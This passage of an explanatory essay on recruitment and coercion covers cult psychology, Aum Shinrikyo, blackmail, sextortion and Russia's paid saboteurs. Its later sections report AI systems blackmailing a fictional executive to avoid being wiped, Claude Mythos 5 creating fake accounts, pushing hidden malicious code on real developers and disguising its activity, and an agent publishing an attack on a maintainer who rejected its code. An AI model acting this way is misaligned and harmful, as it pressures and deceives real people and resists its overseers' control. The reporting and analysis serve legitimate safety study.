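- Doctrine over person: when members' own experience contradicts the doctrine, they must distrust the experience.
- The dispensing of existence: the group decides whose life counts.

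Lifton considered milieu control the most basic of these, though he thought it was never complete. He also noticed that forced confession can backfire. People who must confess constantly learn to perform, giving up small secrets to protect larger ones, which often include doubts about the movement. Others stop trusting the group but see no way out, so they get good at anticipating what it wants. Leaders may therefore know a lot about their members and still misjudge who is loyal.

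Lifton's list describes an environment, but it doesn't show how much each theme contributes or how many people the environment changes. Many of his subjects had been in prison, whereas members of a cult that doesn't confine them can leave. The economist Laurence Iannaccone has an explanation of how such a cult keeps its members that doesn't require manipulation.

### Why strange rules can pay

Worship is better when the others present are enthusiastic, so a congregation suffers if too many members attend but contribute little. Iannaccone (1992) showed in *Sacrifice and Stigma* that rational members can gain from rules that look pointless or humiliating, because the rules keep out people who would contribute little. Carvalho, another economist who models religions as clubs, lists unconventional dress, speech, diet and sexual practices among the markers that keep them out.

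An invented example shows how this works. Half of a congregation is devoted and puts in 10 hours a week, and the other half is casual and puts in 2, so the average is 6. Suppose devoted members get one unit of benefit for each hour of that average, or 6 units, while casual members get 0.3 units per hour, or 1.8. The group now requires odd clothing, and the resulting ridicule takes 3.5 units from each wearer. Even if everyone else put in 10 hours, a casual member would get only about 3 units, less than the ridicule takes away, so the casual members leave. The average rises to 10, and the devoted members get 10 units, or 6.5 after subtracting the 3.5. They are better off than before, even though the clothes themselves are worth nothing to anyone.

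Burdensome rules also make outside life less attractive to those who stay. Members have more reason to spend the evening with fellow believers if strangers mock them in the street.

Lifton argues that the group changes people. In Iannaccone's account, strict rules mostly select people who were already willing, then give them reasons to put in more. If a strict group relaxed, Lifton would expect members to recover their own judgement as outside information reached them, while Iannaccone would expect half-hearted people to join and the devoted to get less out of it. Real groups probably both select people and change them. For example, giving up a career for a cult proves a member's devotion at the time, and a year later the lost career is also a reason to stay.

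### The brainwashing dispute

In the 1970s many parents and some psychologists concluded that the techniques cults used were changing people. Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist who testified in court cases about cults, interviewed nearly 300 current and former members. In a 1979 article that Langone (2005) quotes, she wrote that social and psychological pressures in these groups "amount to conditioning techniques", whether or not anyone intended them to. She thought almost anyone could be susceptible.

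Early evidence about cults came from an unusual set of former members. Langone compares an earlier survey of 426 people with his own survey of 301 people from 101 groups. In the earlier survey, 44% had belonged to the Unification Church, compared with 5% in Langone's, and 70% had been through "deprogramming", compared with 13%. Deprogrammers, usually hired by the family, tried to break a person's attachment to the group. They told people that the cult had brainwashed them, which could have led many to say so later.

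The sociologist Thomas Robbins and the psychologist Dick Anthony objected that Singer's side was presenting a philosophical claim as a scientific one, since no experiment can detect whether a convert has lost free will. Introvigne, in *Brainwashing*, argues that the accusation is circular. He says people assume a group brainwashes its members because nobody would otherwise believe such strange things, and then call it a cult because it brainwashes. He adds that most scholars who study new religions reject the theory. Eileen Barker, who had counted how few of the Unification Church's workshop guests joined, thought critics used the word "brainwashing" mainly for conversions they disliked.

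Zablocki tried to rescue the idea of brainwashing by dropping the parts that nobody could test. He agreed that free will was outside the scope of science, and he didn't try to explain why people join. His theory covers what happens after they join, when a group puts some members through repeated confession and alternating attack and kindness until they adopt a new identity. If the process works, it produces what he calls a "deployable agent", a member who keeps obeying when nobody is watching. He predicts that a group will do this only if it saves more work on surveillance than the process takes. A group that sends members on distant missions might therefore gain a lot from it, unlike a commune that always keeps them in sight.

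Anthony replied with 103 pages of criticism. Zablocki divided them into 98 propositions and concluded that none was critical, relevant and correct all at once. His verdict is better evidence of how hostile the dispute had become than of who was right. Kent and Lindquist (2020), in *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology*, point out that both sides had personal or financial stakes. Scholars on each side earned fees as expert witnesses, and some new religions sponsored research. Robbins and Anthony were involved with the movement around the Indian guru Meher Baba, and two scholars who defend the idea of brainwashing, Alexandra Stein and Janja Lalich, had each spent years in a political cult.

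### What the psychologists rejected

People who say that science has settled the matter often cite a decision by the American Psychological Association (APA). In the 1980s the APA had a task force on deceptive and indirect persuasion, chaired by Singer and including Langone. Thomas (1986), in *APA Memorandum on Brainwashing 1986*, told the task force that most members of the responsible board thought its draft was good. Five months later, after two outside experts and two board members had reviewed the draft, the board rejected it. The board wrote in its *Memorandum* (American Psychological Association, 1987) that the report lacked "the scientific rigor and evenhanded critical approach" that the APA's approval required.

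The outside reviewers were harsh. Jeffrey Fisher, a social psychologist, said the evidence didn't support some of the conclusions, though he also noted that no good data existed. Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi wrote that "brainwashing" explained nothing and that psychologists knew little about techniques of persuasion in general. He was unsympathetic to the cults, and later criticised colleagues for working too closely with them.

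The board had rejected a report, but it also said it did not have enough information to take a position on the theory. *Mind Control in New Religious Movements* quotes a 1997 newspaper article in which Introvigne nevertheless told Italian readers that the APA had officially declared brainwashing theories of religion unscientific.

### What the drop-outs prove

Barker's figures on joining and leaving refute the claim that the Unification Church had a technique nobody could resist or escape. They also make it unlikely that the workshops alone turned ordinary visitors into obedient followers.

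High turnover doesn't refute Zablocki's theory, which concerns the few who stay. Suppose 1,000 people join a group, 900 leave within two years, and the group's methods make 20 of the rest willing to do anything the leader asks. The group's turnover would be much like a gym's, but the leader would still have 20 dangerous followers. Barker herself came close to accepting that this can happen. Kent and Lindquist quote her on a convicted terrorist whom others had groomed as a suicide bomber. Barker thought social pressures had controlled the woman's mind to an "almost irresistible and irreversible degree".

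The drop-out figures don't support Zablocki either. He suggests measuring how hard members would find it to leave, before and after the process. But devoted members might demand a larger bribe to leave simply because they had grown to love the group, as a happily married person would refuse a million dollars to divorce. Researchers would also need to compare them with similar members who skipped the process to tell how much it had added. Another of his tests, which is more promising, tracks when members change their minds as a group changes its doctrine. Members who think for themselves should do so at various times, some before the leader, while the uncritically obedient should always do so just after the leader. This would separate obedience from agreement, but it wouldn't show what had caused the obedience.

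### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is strong evidence that a group can lead educated people to kill. On 20 March 1995 its members released sarin, a nerve agent, on five Tokyo subway trains, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

Shoko Asahara founded Aum Shinrikyo as a yoga school in the 1980s. Watanabe (2005), in *Aum Shinrikyō*, puts its peak membership in Japan at about 1,000 full-time members who had renounced the world and 10,000 lay members, with another 20,000 or more in Russia. The average age was about thirty, and many had degrees from elite universities. They included a heart specialist and the youngest person ever to pass the Japanese bar exam, according to Fair Observer (2015).

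Many recruits wanted more from life than a career. *A Guilty Verdict for the Last Aum Defendant* (2015), by a journalist who attended many of the hearings, describes a young man who distrusted religion and went to an Aum centre to persuade a friend to leave. Talk of saving humanity from an approaching Armageddon won him over, and he later took part in murders. It also describes a physics graduate who joined without meaning to give up his ordinary life. After Asahara asked him who would save the world if young people like him didn't, he turned down a research job at a leading company and cut himself off from a close family. Six years later he was one of the subway attackers.

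Full-time members gave Aum all their assets, worked on very little sleep and heard no outside news. Yoga sometimes produced visions of bright light, which members took as proof of Asahara's power. The cult later gave them LSD and methamphetamine to produce such experiences faster. It taught that if an instruction seemed wrong to a member, he or she hadn't advanced far enough spiritually. Several people who left said fear of damnation had driven them back.

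Aum's killings began with a cover-up. In 1988 a member died by accident during ascetic training, and Asahara and his closest followers secretly cremated the body. One of those involved, Shuji Taguchi, later said he would go to the police, and others killed him on Asahara's orders. Aum then justified the murder by adapting *poa*, a Buddhist idea about guiding the souls of the dead. It reasoned that Taguchi would have suffered for ages in hell if he had betrayed the truth, so killing him had saved him. In November 1989 members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who was helping members' families, along with his wife and baby son. According to Fair Observer, the doctor Tomomasa Nakagawa said he felt elated when Asahara chose him for these murders, because it meant he was advanced enough to save others.

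Only a small minority took part in the worst crimes. Prosecutors indicted 192 people, the last of them after his capture in 2012. *Impact and Ramifications* (Baffelli and Reader, 2012) reports the outcome for the first 189. Courts sentenced 13 to death and five to life in prison, a total equal to less than 2% of the full-time membership. Another 87 received suspended sentences, which suggests that many had committed lesser offences. Of the five who released the gas, one was a physician and the others were trained scientists. Four of the five had never killed before.

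Fair Observer's article rejects mind control as an explanation. Aum had a high turnover too, and the members who killed sincerely believed in what they were doing and helped to develop the doctrine that justified it. This is a good argument against picturing them as robots, but the methods Lifton describes are meant to produce sincere belief, so the killers' sincerity doesn't show that the methods had no effect. Many defendants came to regret their crimes after being interrogated and hearing victims' relatives in court. This fits the idea that their surroundings in the cult had sustained their belief, though people facing execution also had a strong reason to show remorse. The courts refused to treat mind control as a mitigating factor.

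In about 2004, Aum had 735 lay followers and 578 full-time members living in its facilities, according to a press report reproduced in *Aum Shinri-kyo and Related Controversies* by CESNUR, an Italian centre that studies new religions. Lay membership had fallen by about 93% since 1995, but the number of residents by only 42%. Some of the residents may have been new, but the people who had given up most were apparently the most likely to stay after the whole country had learned what the group had done. Either their sacrifices had trapped them or they had been the most devoted all along.

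Aum also found its scientists among the thousands of idealistic people Asahara drew in, so it never had to win over a scientist chosen in advance. Asahara then had years to see which of them would do as he asked.

### Attachment to chatbots

Far more people appear to be attached to chatbots than ever belonged to Aum. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the estimate implies about 1.2 million people a week, roughly a hundred times Aum's Japanese membership. OpenAI warned that such rare cases are hard to detect and that its estimates could change.

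Anthropic's researchers used an AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for signs that the chatbot was weakening people's own judgement (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, *Who's in Charge?*, 2026). Severe attachment appeared in about one conversation in 1,200 and severe dependence in about one in 2,500. In about one in 3,900, the user treated Claude as an authority to an extreme degree. These are shares of conversations, so they aren't comparable with OpenAI's share of users.

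The same researchers found a severe risk of Claude steering someone's actions away from their own values in about one in 6,000 conversations. In some cases the user had clearly acted on Claude's response, for instance by sending a partner or relative a message it had written, and then regretted it. These users were deferring to Claude, but they had usually asked it for the words, and Claude wasn't pursuing a plan of its own.

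### Can a chatbot be a group?

A chatbot can provide several of the things a cult does. It gives users attention at any hour, it can develop a private vocabulary with them, and many people already confess to it. Losing it can hurt, as the protests over GPT-4o's withdrawal showed. But users can still read the news and messages from worried relatives on the same phone, so a chatbot has nothing like what Lifton called milieu control, which is control over the information and communication that reach a member. A user who quits also keeps their home and job, which someone leaving a cult may lose.

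In 2025 some users began to build groups around their chatbots, as Adele Lopez described in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. From about April, people wrote online that their chatbot, often GPT-4o, had "awakened", and many of the chatbots used the same mystical language about spirals and recursion. Users started forums and websites, published manifestos the chatbots had written, campaigned for AI rights and passed messages between chatbots. They also shared texts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots.

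These communities had a doctrine and a jargon, and members encouraged each other, but they had no common leader, and anyone could join or leave without giving anything up. By Iannaccone's reasoning, a group that demands so little should attract many half-hearted members. Lopez worked from public posts, which can't show how many people were involved or how many were playing a game. Chatbots also wrote much of the text, so its volume probably exaggerates the number of believers.

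Software could also play the other members. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), Song and colleagues had people discuss social issues with either one AI agent or several. People felt more pressure to agree with several, and their opinions moved further, even though the content of the conversation was the same. The discussion was brief, and the participants had no friendships to lose. Someone who believed the other members were human might feel the pressure more strongly, but a simulated group couldn't take over a person's housing, meals and sleep as Aum did.

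### Attachment and obedience

There is very little evidence that attachment to a chatbot has made anyone obey a harmful request. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a loaded crossbow, in the grounds of Windsor Castle. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend. When he told it that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. But he already planned to kill the Queen when he told the chatbot about it, and the chatbot encouraged him but did not give him orders. He was also psychotic at the time.

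In an American lawsuit from March 2026, a father claims that Google's Gemini sent his son, who had come to see it as his wife, to a site near Miami's airport with knives to intercept a truck. No truck came, and the son later took his own life. Google has responded that Gemini told him it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis line. If the allegation is true, a user attached to a chatbot went out prepared for violence because it told him to. But he was alone and delusional, whereas Asahara could rely on five educated followers to attack five trains on the same morning.

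## Blackmail, threats and pressure

Someone who believes in a cause will work for it without being watched, but someone who acts under threat stops when the threat stops working, so the coercer has to keep up the pressure. This is easy to do with a prisoner but hard with a civil servant who goes home every evening.

### What a threat needs

To coerce someone, a recruiter needs something to hold over them, such as a secret or a debt. The victim must believe that the recruiter will carry out the threat, and the demand must hurt less than exposure would. The victim must also believe that giving in will end the matter. The economist Thomas Schelling made this last point in *Arms and Influence*, where he argued that the threat "one more step and I shoot" works only if the person believes that stopping will prevent the shot.

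Suppose exposure would be as bad for the victim as losing an amount of money *L*, and meeting the demand would be as bad as losing *D*. The victim puts the chance of exposure at *p* after refusing and *q* after giving in. Giving in is better than refusing only if *D* + *qL* is less than *pL*, so *D* must be less than (*p* − *q*) × *L*. If *L* is $20,000 and paying would cut the chance of exposure from 60% to 10%, the victim should be willing to pay up to $10,000. If paying would cut it only to 50%, the limit is $2,000. If the blackmailer's promises are worthless, so that paying would not lower the chance at all, a victim who thinks it through should pay nothing.

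The victim can also confess to their employer or the police. Employees are harder to blackmail if their employer is lenient with early confessions than if it sacks people for admitting to an affair.

### Why case officers avoid threats

During the Cold War, American officials warned everyone with a security clearance that illegal or "deviant" behaviour could expose them to blackmail. Burkett says compromise most often begins with a mistake by the target, who then thinks only a foreign service can help hide it. But coercion accounts for only a small share of the motives recorded for American spies, and Burkett considers coerced people poor recruits because they do the minimum and are often angry. A case officer also has to meet them abroad, where both may be breaking the law and the recruit has plenty of chances to double-cross the officer or turn violent.

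Doing the minimum is especially damaging in espionage because the officer can rarely tell what the human agent could have brought but didn't.

Burkett notes that American police regularly coerce informants by overlooking offences or reducing the consequences in exchange for help. Police have advantages over a case officer because they can arrest an informant who stops cooperating, and a prosecutor can put a deal in writing, which gives the informant some reason to think the threat will end. A blackmailed spy has no such assurance, because once they steal the first document, the recruiter has a worse secret to hold over them.

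Burkett's view is based on professional experience, not on a comparison of coerced spies with willing ones. It may also be partly self-serving, since an intelligence service would rather say that it persuades people than that it threatens them. Still, his reasons apply specifically to people who are free to move around and whose work is hard to check.

### Locked in a compound

Fraud gangs in Southeast Asia get a lot of work out of people by coercing them. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected scam compounds in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. In 2023 the UN human rights office estimated that gangs might be forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia to carry out online fraud.

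Many of these workers arrive through trafficking or false job offers. The gang then overcharges them for basic amenities, which keeps them in debt. One insider described a bill for "breathing seaside air". Managers set quotas and threaten violence against workers who miss them. They also buy protection from local authorities, so a worker who escapes may not get help from the police.

These workers have as much reason to be resentful as Burkett's coerced spies, but their resentment harms the gang less. They can't leave, they often copy and paste from scripts, and every message leaves a record that a manager can check. Even those who do the minimum still have to meet a quota. Managers carry out the theft itself, which also limits the damage a resentful worker can do.

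According to figures that Gressel and colleagues cite, criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years. That total includes money stolen by willing workers, so it doesn't measure how much coercion adds. The interviewees were also mostly trafficking survivors, who may have had a harder time than workers who chose to stay.

### Sexual extortion

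In online sexual extortion, or sextortion, a blackmailer controls the victim remotely by obtaining an intimate image and threatening to send it to the victim's family and friends unless the victim pays or supplies more images. Between October 2021 and March 2023, the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations received more than 13,000 reports of financial sextortion of minors. There were at least 12,600 victims, mostly boys, and at least 20 of them took their own lives.

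One of the victims was a 17-year-old in Michigan. In March 2022 two brothers in Lagos, posing as a girl on a hacked Instagram account, demanded $1,000 from him. He sent $300, and they demanded more. He took his own life within hours of the first contact. In 2024 an American court sentenced each brother to 17 and a half years in prison.

By the arithmetic above, paying makes little sense, because the blackmailer keeps a copy of the image and can demand more. But a frightened teenager who has minutes to decide and is too ashamed to ask for advice is in no position to work that out. Speed and isolation keep victims from hearing other views, much as a cult's compound does. The FBI therefore advises victims to stop replying, keep the messages and tell someone. Take It Down, a free service from an American child-protection charity, makes a digital fingerprint of an image so that participating platforms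 can block copies, which weakens the threat.

The sums per person are usually small. In 2024 the FBI's complaint centre received nearly 55,000 reports of sextortion and related extortion, with losses of $33.5 million, or about $600 per report. Many of those who complained had presumably paid nothing. The figures leave out people who blocked the blackmailer and told nobody, so we can't tell from them how often such threats succeed.

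In June 2023 the FBI warned that criminals were also using AI to turn ordinary photographs from social media into fake explicit images. A blackmailer who does this doesn't need to discover a secret or trick anyone into sending a picture. If fakes become common enough, people may stop believing real images too, which would weaken the threat, but that does little to help teenagers whose classmates receive such images now.

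### What an AI would lack

Coercion works in a cult compound because people are confined, and in sextortion because the victim can meet the demand quickly. Espionage usually has neither advantage, because it takes months or years of cooperation from someone who can go to the police at any time.

An AI system couldn't confine anyone unless it already had human helpers willing to stand guard. It could still make one-off demands, such as a single payment or approval. An AI that reads a company's email might also learn people's secrets through its normal work, and it could carry out a threat to reveal them just by sending a message. But it could keep copies as easily as a human blackmailer, so its promise to stop would be no more believable. Being reported by a victim would also be a greater risk to an AI whose owners can switch it off than to a blackmailer in another country.

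### Blackmail in a simulated company

The best-known evidence that AI systems will try blackmail comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of tests that Anthropic published in June 2025. Researchers gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional company. In the main scenario, they instructed the model to promote American industrial competitiveness. The model then read that an executive called Kyle Johnson planned to wipe it at five o'clock that afternoon. Other emails revealed that he was having an affair.

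Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often misunderstood the scenario, and in an adapted version their rates were 9% and 1%. In a control version, where nobody planned to replace the model and its goal didn't conflict with the company's, none of the models blackmailed anyone. Explicit instructions not to use personal information as leverage made blackmail less frequent but didn't stop it.

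The researchers designed the scenario to make blackmail the obvious way for the model to avoid deletion. It combined a secret, a deadline and a single person who could stop the deletion, which rarely occur together in real offices. The models may also have treated the scenario as fiction, but that alone can't explain the headline rates. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it concluded that it was real and 7% of those where it concluded that it was being tested, so suspecting a test seems to have made it behave better.

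The tests measured only an AI's willingness to blackmail. Johnson was fictional, so they couldn't show whether a real executive would have cancelled the deletion, called the IT department or told his wife. Someone who gave in would also have a good reason to switch the AI off sooner, because it would still know his secret and could make another demand the next day.

Anthropic reported in 2026 that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had not resorted to blackmail in this test. That is a large improvement, but developers had known about the scenario for months by then, and a model can learn to pass a well-known test without becoming equally careful in other situations.

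### Fake accounts and a real maintainer

In July 2026 a later Claude model put pressure on a real person. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, was running an exercise in which models had to retrieve protected data from a small simulated network. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, counted 10 runs out of 122 in which a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to Claude Mythos 5, which had 43 runs.

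In the worst run, Mythos 5 failed to reach the data by permitted means. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model then noticed a machine on the test network contacting GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It picked a project it believed the machine downloaded software from, though the project's developers had nothing to do with the test. It researched them, then submitted a change containing hidden malicious code. The Record reports that the model posted endorsements from fake accounts and sent emails under false names. When someone publicly challenged the change, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also told a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair".

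A human maintainer refused the code despite the pressure. AISI found no real-world harm, but warned that several cases came close to causing it and that preventing it had depended on people being alert.

The fake accounts made it look as though other people wanted the change, which Burkett would call social proof. Mythos 5 made no threat that would count as blackmail and held no secret over the maintainer, who could say no.

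Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. AISI thinks it was persistently pursuing a very hard task. Mistaken instructions sometimes made the task harder by ruling out the intended solution, but in some runs the model went beyond the test even with the right instructions.

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. To find out how much this mattered, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident with simulated responses and no internet access. They edited the model's summary of its work so far, inserting as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample, although when asked separately it mostly said that attacking would harm a real person. When the researchers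 also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The model's arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often poor. It treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found favoured carrying on, a pattern they call "motivated reasoning". A model's sincere-sounding belief that nobody will get hurt is therefore a poor safeguard.

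The same researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

These figures count all attempts to deliver code, including those that put no pressure on anyone, so they aren't rates of coercion. The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement would hold outside a test. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so its 32% figure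 may not reflect what it would do on the real internet.

### An attack on a maintainer who said no

An AI agent had already publicly attacked a software maintainer in February 2026, outside any test. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts. Willison (2026) recounts that an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small improvement to the program's speed, and Shambaugh closed the proposal because it was clearly the work of an AI. The project required a human to take part in any new contribution, and he had set this task aside for beginners to learn from. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking him.

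Matplotlib didn't accept the code, and its developers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having. But the post won sympathy. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the AI agent's side, usually where people had linked directly to its post. This is only his impression from the comments he happened to read, though he had little reason to exaggerate how many people sided against him.

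The attack was badly timed as coercion because the AI agent published it at once. The agent could no longer threaten to publish, and Shambaugh had little left to protect by giving in. He could also answer publicly on his own blog, unlike someone with a secret to hide.

The person running the AI agent later came forward anonymously and called it a "social experiment". The Decoder reports that the operator denied commissioning the post or reading it before publication, and apologised to Shambaugh. If that is true, the agent retaliated against him without anyone asking it to. But the operator has an obvious reason to deny responsibility for the post, and had chosen to let the agent publish unsupervised.

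Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh argued that it made little difference whether a human was behind the attack, because one person with a hundred AI agents could now harass thousands of people. He is probably right about harassment, but coercing thousands of people would be harder, since each would have to believe that giving in would make the harassment stop.

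## Hiring people who do not know whom they serve

A recruiter who can't threaten people and has no time to befriend them can still pay them. The whole transaction may consist of an advertisement, a short chat, a task and a payment, and the worker may never learn who wanted the task done.

Russia has hired many people in Europe this way since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. European governments expelled hundreds of Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover. Moscow then had former recruiters for Wagner, a Russian mercenary group, find replacements, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit 'Disposable' Saboteurs in Europe*. *Quantity Has a Quality All of Its Own* (2025), by the American research organisation CNA, describes a shift from precision to numbers, with many cheap, low-level agents replacing a few expensive recruits.

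### A chat with "Privet Bot"

*‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024), by the investigative reporting network OCCRP, describes a journalist's exchange with a Telegram account called Privet Bot ("Hi Bot"). The journalist wrote to the account in July 2024, posing as Valeri Ivanov, a 26-year-old Estonian who wanted extra money. A Wagner-linked channel with 550,000 subscribers had advertised the account at least eight times in a year. One advert showed industrial fires that pro-Russian saboteurs had supposedly started in Romania, but the footage came from unrelated accidents.

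Automated menus asked Ivanov for his language and country, and then a recruiter, apparently human, took over. He asked for Ivanov's name, birthplace, military experience and proof of identity, and accepted a fake scan. He said missions paid from $10,000 and asked which of several crimes Ivanov could handle, such as burning a truck full of military equipment or killing someone. Ivanov said he could do the arson. The recruiter told him to practise first with a petrol bomb and send a video. When Ivanov asked for the address of a target, the recruiter told him to suggest one himself.

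The journalists stopped there, so nobody knows whether the recruiter would have paid. Nobody has linked the account to an actual attack, but officials from four security agencies said the chat closely resembled cases they had seen.

The reporters had given Ivanov a family, a home town and hobbies in case the recruiter questioned him closely, but hardly needed this backstory. Other people who made undercover contact had the same experience, according to *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, a January 2026 paper from the British defence think tank RUSI that is based largely on an expert workshop. Recruiters asked for a copy of a passport or a few personal details, checked nothing, and presented a list of tasks. Skipping the checks saves the recruiter a lot of work but also lets in journalists and police officers. An LLM could easily hold such a conversation, since it requires no charm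 and hardly any memory.

Some recruiters start with small jobs. A journalist from the Belgian broadcaster VRT spent months in a pro-Russian hacking group on Telegram. The Brussels Times' *Pro-Russian groups use Telegram to recruit agents in Belgium* reports that the first assignment was to put up ten stickers. The broadcaster BRF reports that it paid $50 in cryptocurrency. Iran's recruiters in Israel have usually started the same way.

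### Who takes the jobs

*More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), a joint project of the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism and the think tank GLOBSEC, counts 151 Russian-linked incidents in Europe between February 2022 and February 2026. Poland had the most, with 31. The report identifies 172 people who took part. About 95% of them had no formal connection with Russian intelligence, and 44 had criminal records. Nearly all of the 172 did it for the money, including most of the 26 who openly supported the Kremlin.

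*Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe* (Schuurman, 2026) analysed 145 people involved in sabotage, arson and similar operations. They were mostly men, typically in their mid-thirties, and Ukrainians, Russians, Moldovans and Bulgarians were heavily over-represented. Some recruits do fit the popular image of a teenager recruited through a video game, but only 25 of the 172 people ICCT studied were 21 or younger, including 11 under 18.

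About half of the people in ICCT's dataset didn't live in the country they attacked. They travelled there to do the job, usually for a few hundred euros, and left straight afterwards. Finding someone willing is much easier for a recruiter who can move people around, because that person doesn't have to live near the target.

More than a third of the people Schuurman studied took part in several operations, and over a quarter worked in several countries, although newspapers often call these recruits "disposable". A commentary in The Moscow Times (2026) objects to the label because Soviet services also gave recruits simple observation tasks at first, and some of those recruits became productive human agents. On this view, Russia is still spotting and developing people, and the only change is that it uses a messaging app instead of a radio set.

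The "more than a third" figure probably overstates how often Russia reuses recruits, because people who do several jobs have more chances to be caught and enter the dataset. Suppose each job carries a 10% risk of capture, and each recruit does either one job or three. If a third of those caught were repeat recruits, repeat recruits would make up only about 16% of everyone hired. Even then, "disposable" would not describe every recruit.

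### What Russia pays

The table shows some prices that recruiters have offered or agreed.

| Task | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Graffiti | A few dollars | RUSI |
| Putting up ten stickers | $50 | BRF |
| Filming vandalism against a British mosque | £100 | ICCT |
| Installing a camera | $400 | RUSI |
| Burning a British police vehicle | £2,500 | ICCT |
| Burning a warehouse in London | £9,000 | The Moscow Times |
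| Burning an IKEA shop in Vilnius | €10,000 | RUSI |
| Murder | Up to $10,000 | RUSI |

Most of these figures are offers, which recruiters can make without paying, so they probably don't show that people demand no more for a murder than for burning a shop. The 18-year-old who set fire to the IKEA got a used car instead of the €10,000. In London, the handlers reportedly cut the £9,000 because the man in charge hadn't waited for their final confirmation. The documented payments are smaller. Laken Pavan, a Canadian teenager, received about $600 in Bitcoin for reconnaissance in Poland, and three saboteurs working for Russian military intelligence received about $1,000 each. According to RUSI, recruiters offer Ukrainians about a tenth of what they offer people in Western Europe, and many recruits get nothing.

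A recruit can't sue a handler, so a handler who expects to use someone only once has little reason to pay. But about 90% of the people in ICCT's dataset acted with at least one other person, and friends often brought in the younger ones. A handler who cheats one recruit may therefore lose several more.

### How often it works

Nobody has published a success rate, because nobody outside the Russian services knows how many people answered the adverts. Indrek Kannik, who directs an Estonian defence research centre, told OCCRP that this kind of mass recruitment is "trash fishing". He thinks the success rate is very low, "but the resource costs are also minimal". If one in 10,000 subscribers to the Wagner-linked channel replied to an advert, the recruiter would have 55 people to talk to, and would lose only a few hours of typing if 54 of them came to nothing.

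Arrest rates are equally uncertain. The Financial Times, as summarised by The Moscow Times, found that the authorities had thwarted more plots than the recruits had carried out. That comparison includes only plots traced to Russia, and plots are much easier to trace after an arrest. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, while ICCT could attribute only 15 incidents in Germany to Russia over four years. Many of the 320 may have had nothing to do with Russia, but if Russia was behind even a tenth of them, most of the people responsible have so far got away with it.

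Russia can tolerate many failed attacks because they can still serve its aims. Participants in RUSI's workshop stressed that a botched attack still frightens people, uses up police time and shows how quickly the authorities respond. Even an arrest can help Russia, since a headline about a Ukrainian saboteur turns Poles against Ukrainian refugees.

An AI with a practical goal would get much less from such recruits. If it needed a machine installed or a parcel collected, a clumsy attempt would achieve nothing and might start an investigation. Cheap hiring would work best for tasks that are easy to repeat and whose failure looks like ordinary incompetence.

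### False flags and cut-outs

On the night of 20 March 2024, three people in their twenties set fire to a warehouse in east London that held humanitarian aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. They filmed the fire, and the video went to Dylan Earl, a petty criminal about their age who had recruited them. Earl was dealing with Wagner through Telegram. *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026) reports that British investigators concluded the three didn't know they were working for Russia.

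Earl was a cut-out between the three and Wagner, as Wagner was between Earl and the Russian state. This protects the people at the top because those below them can't tell police what they don't know. Police who arrest the three can reach Earl, but to get further they need his phone or his cooperation, and even then they may find only an anonymous account. Schuurman's analysis found the same structure across Europe, with intelligence officers working through handlers and intermediaries in separate compartments.

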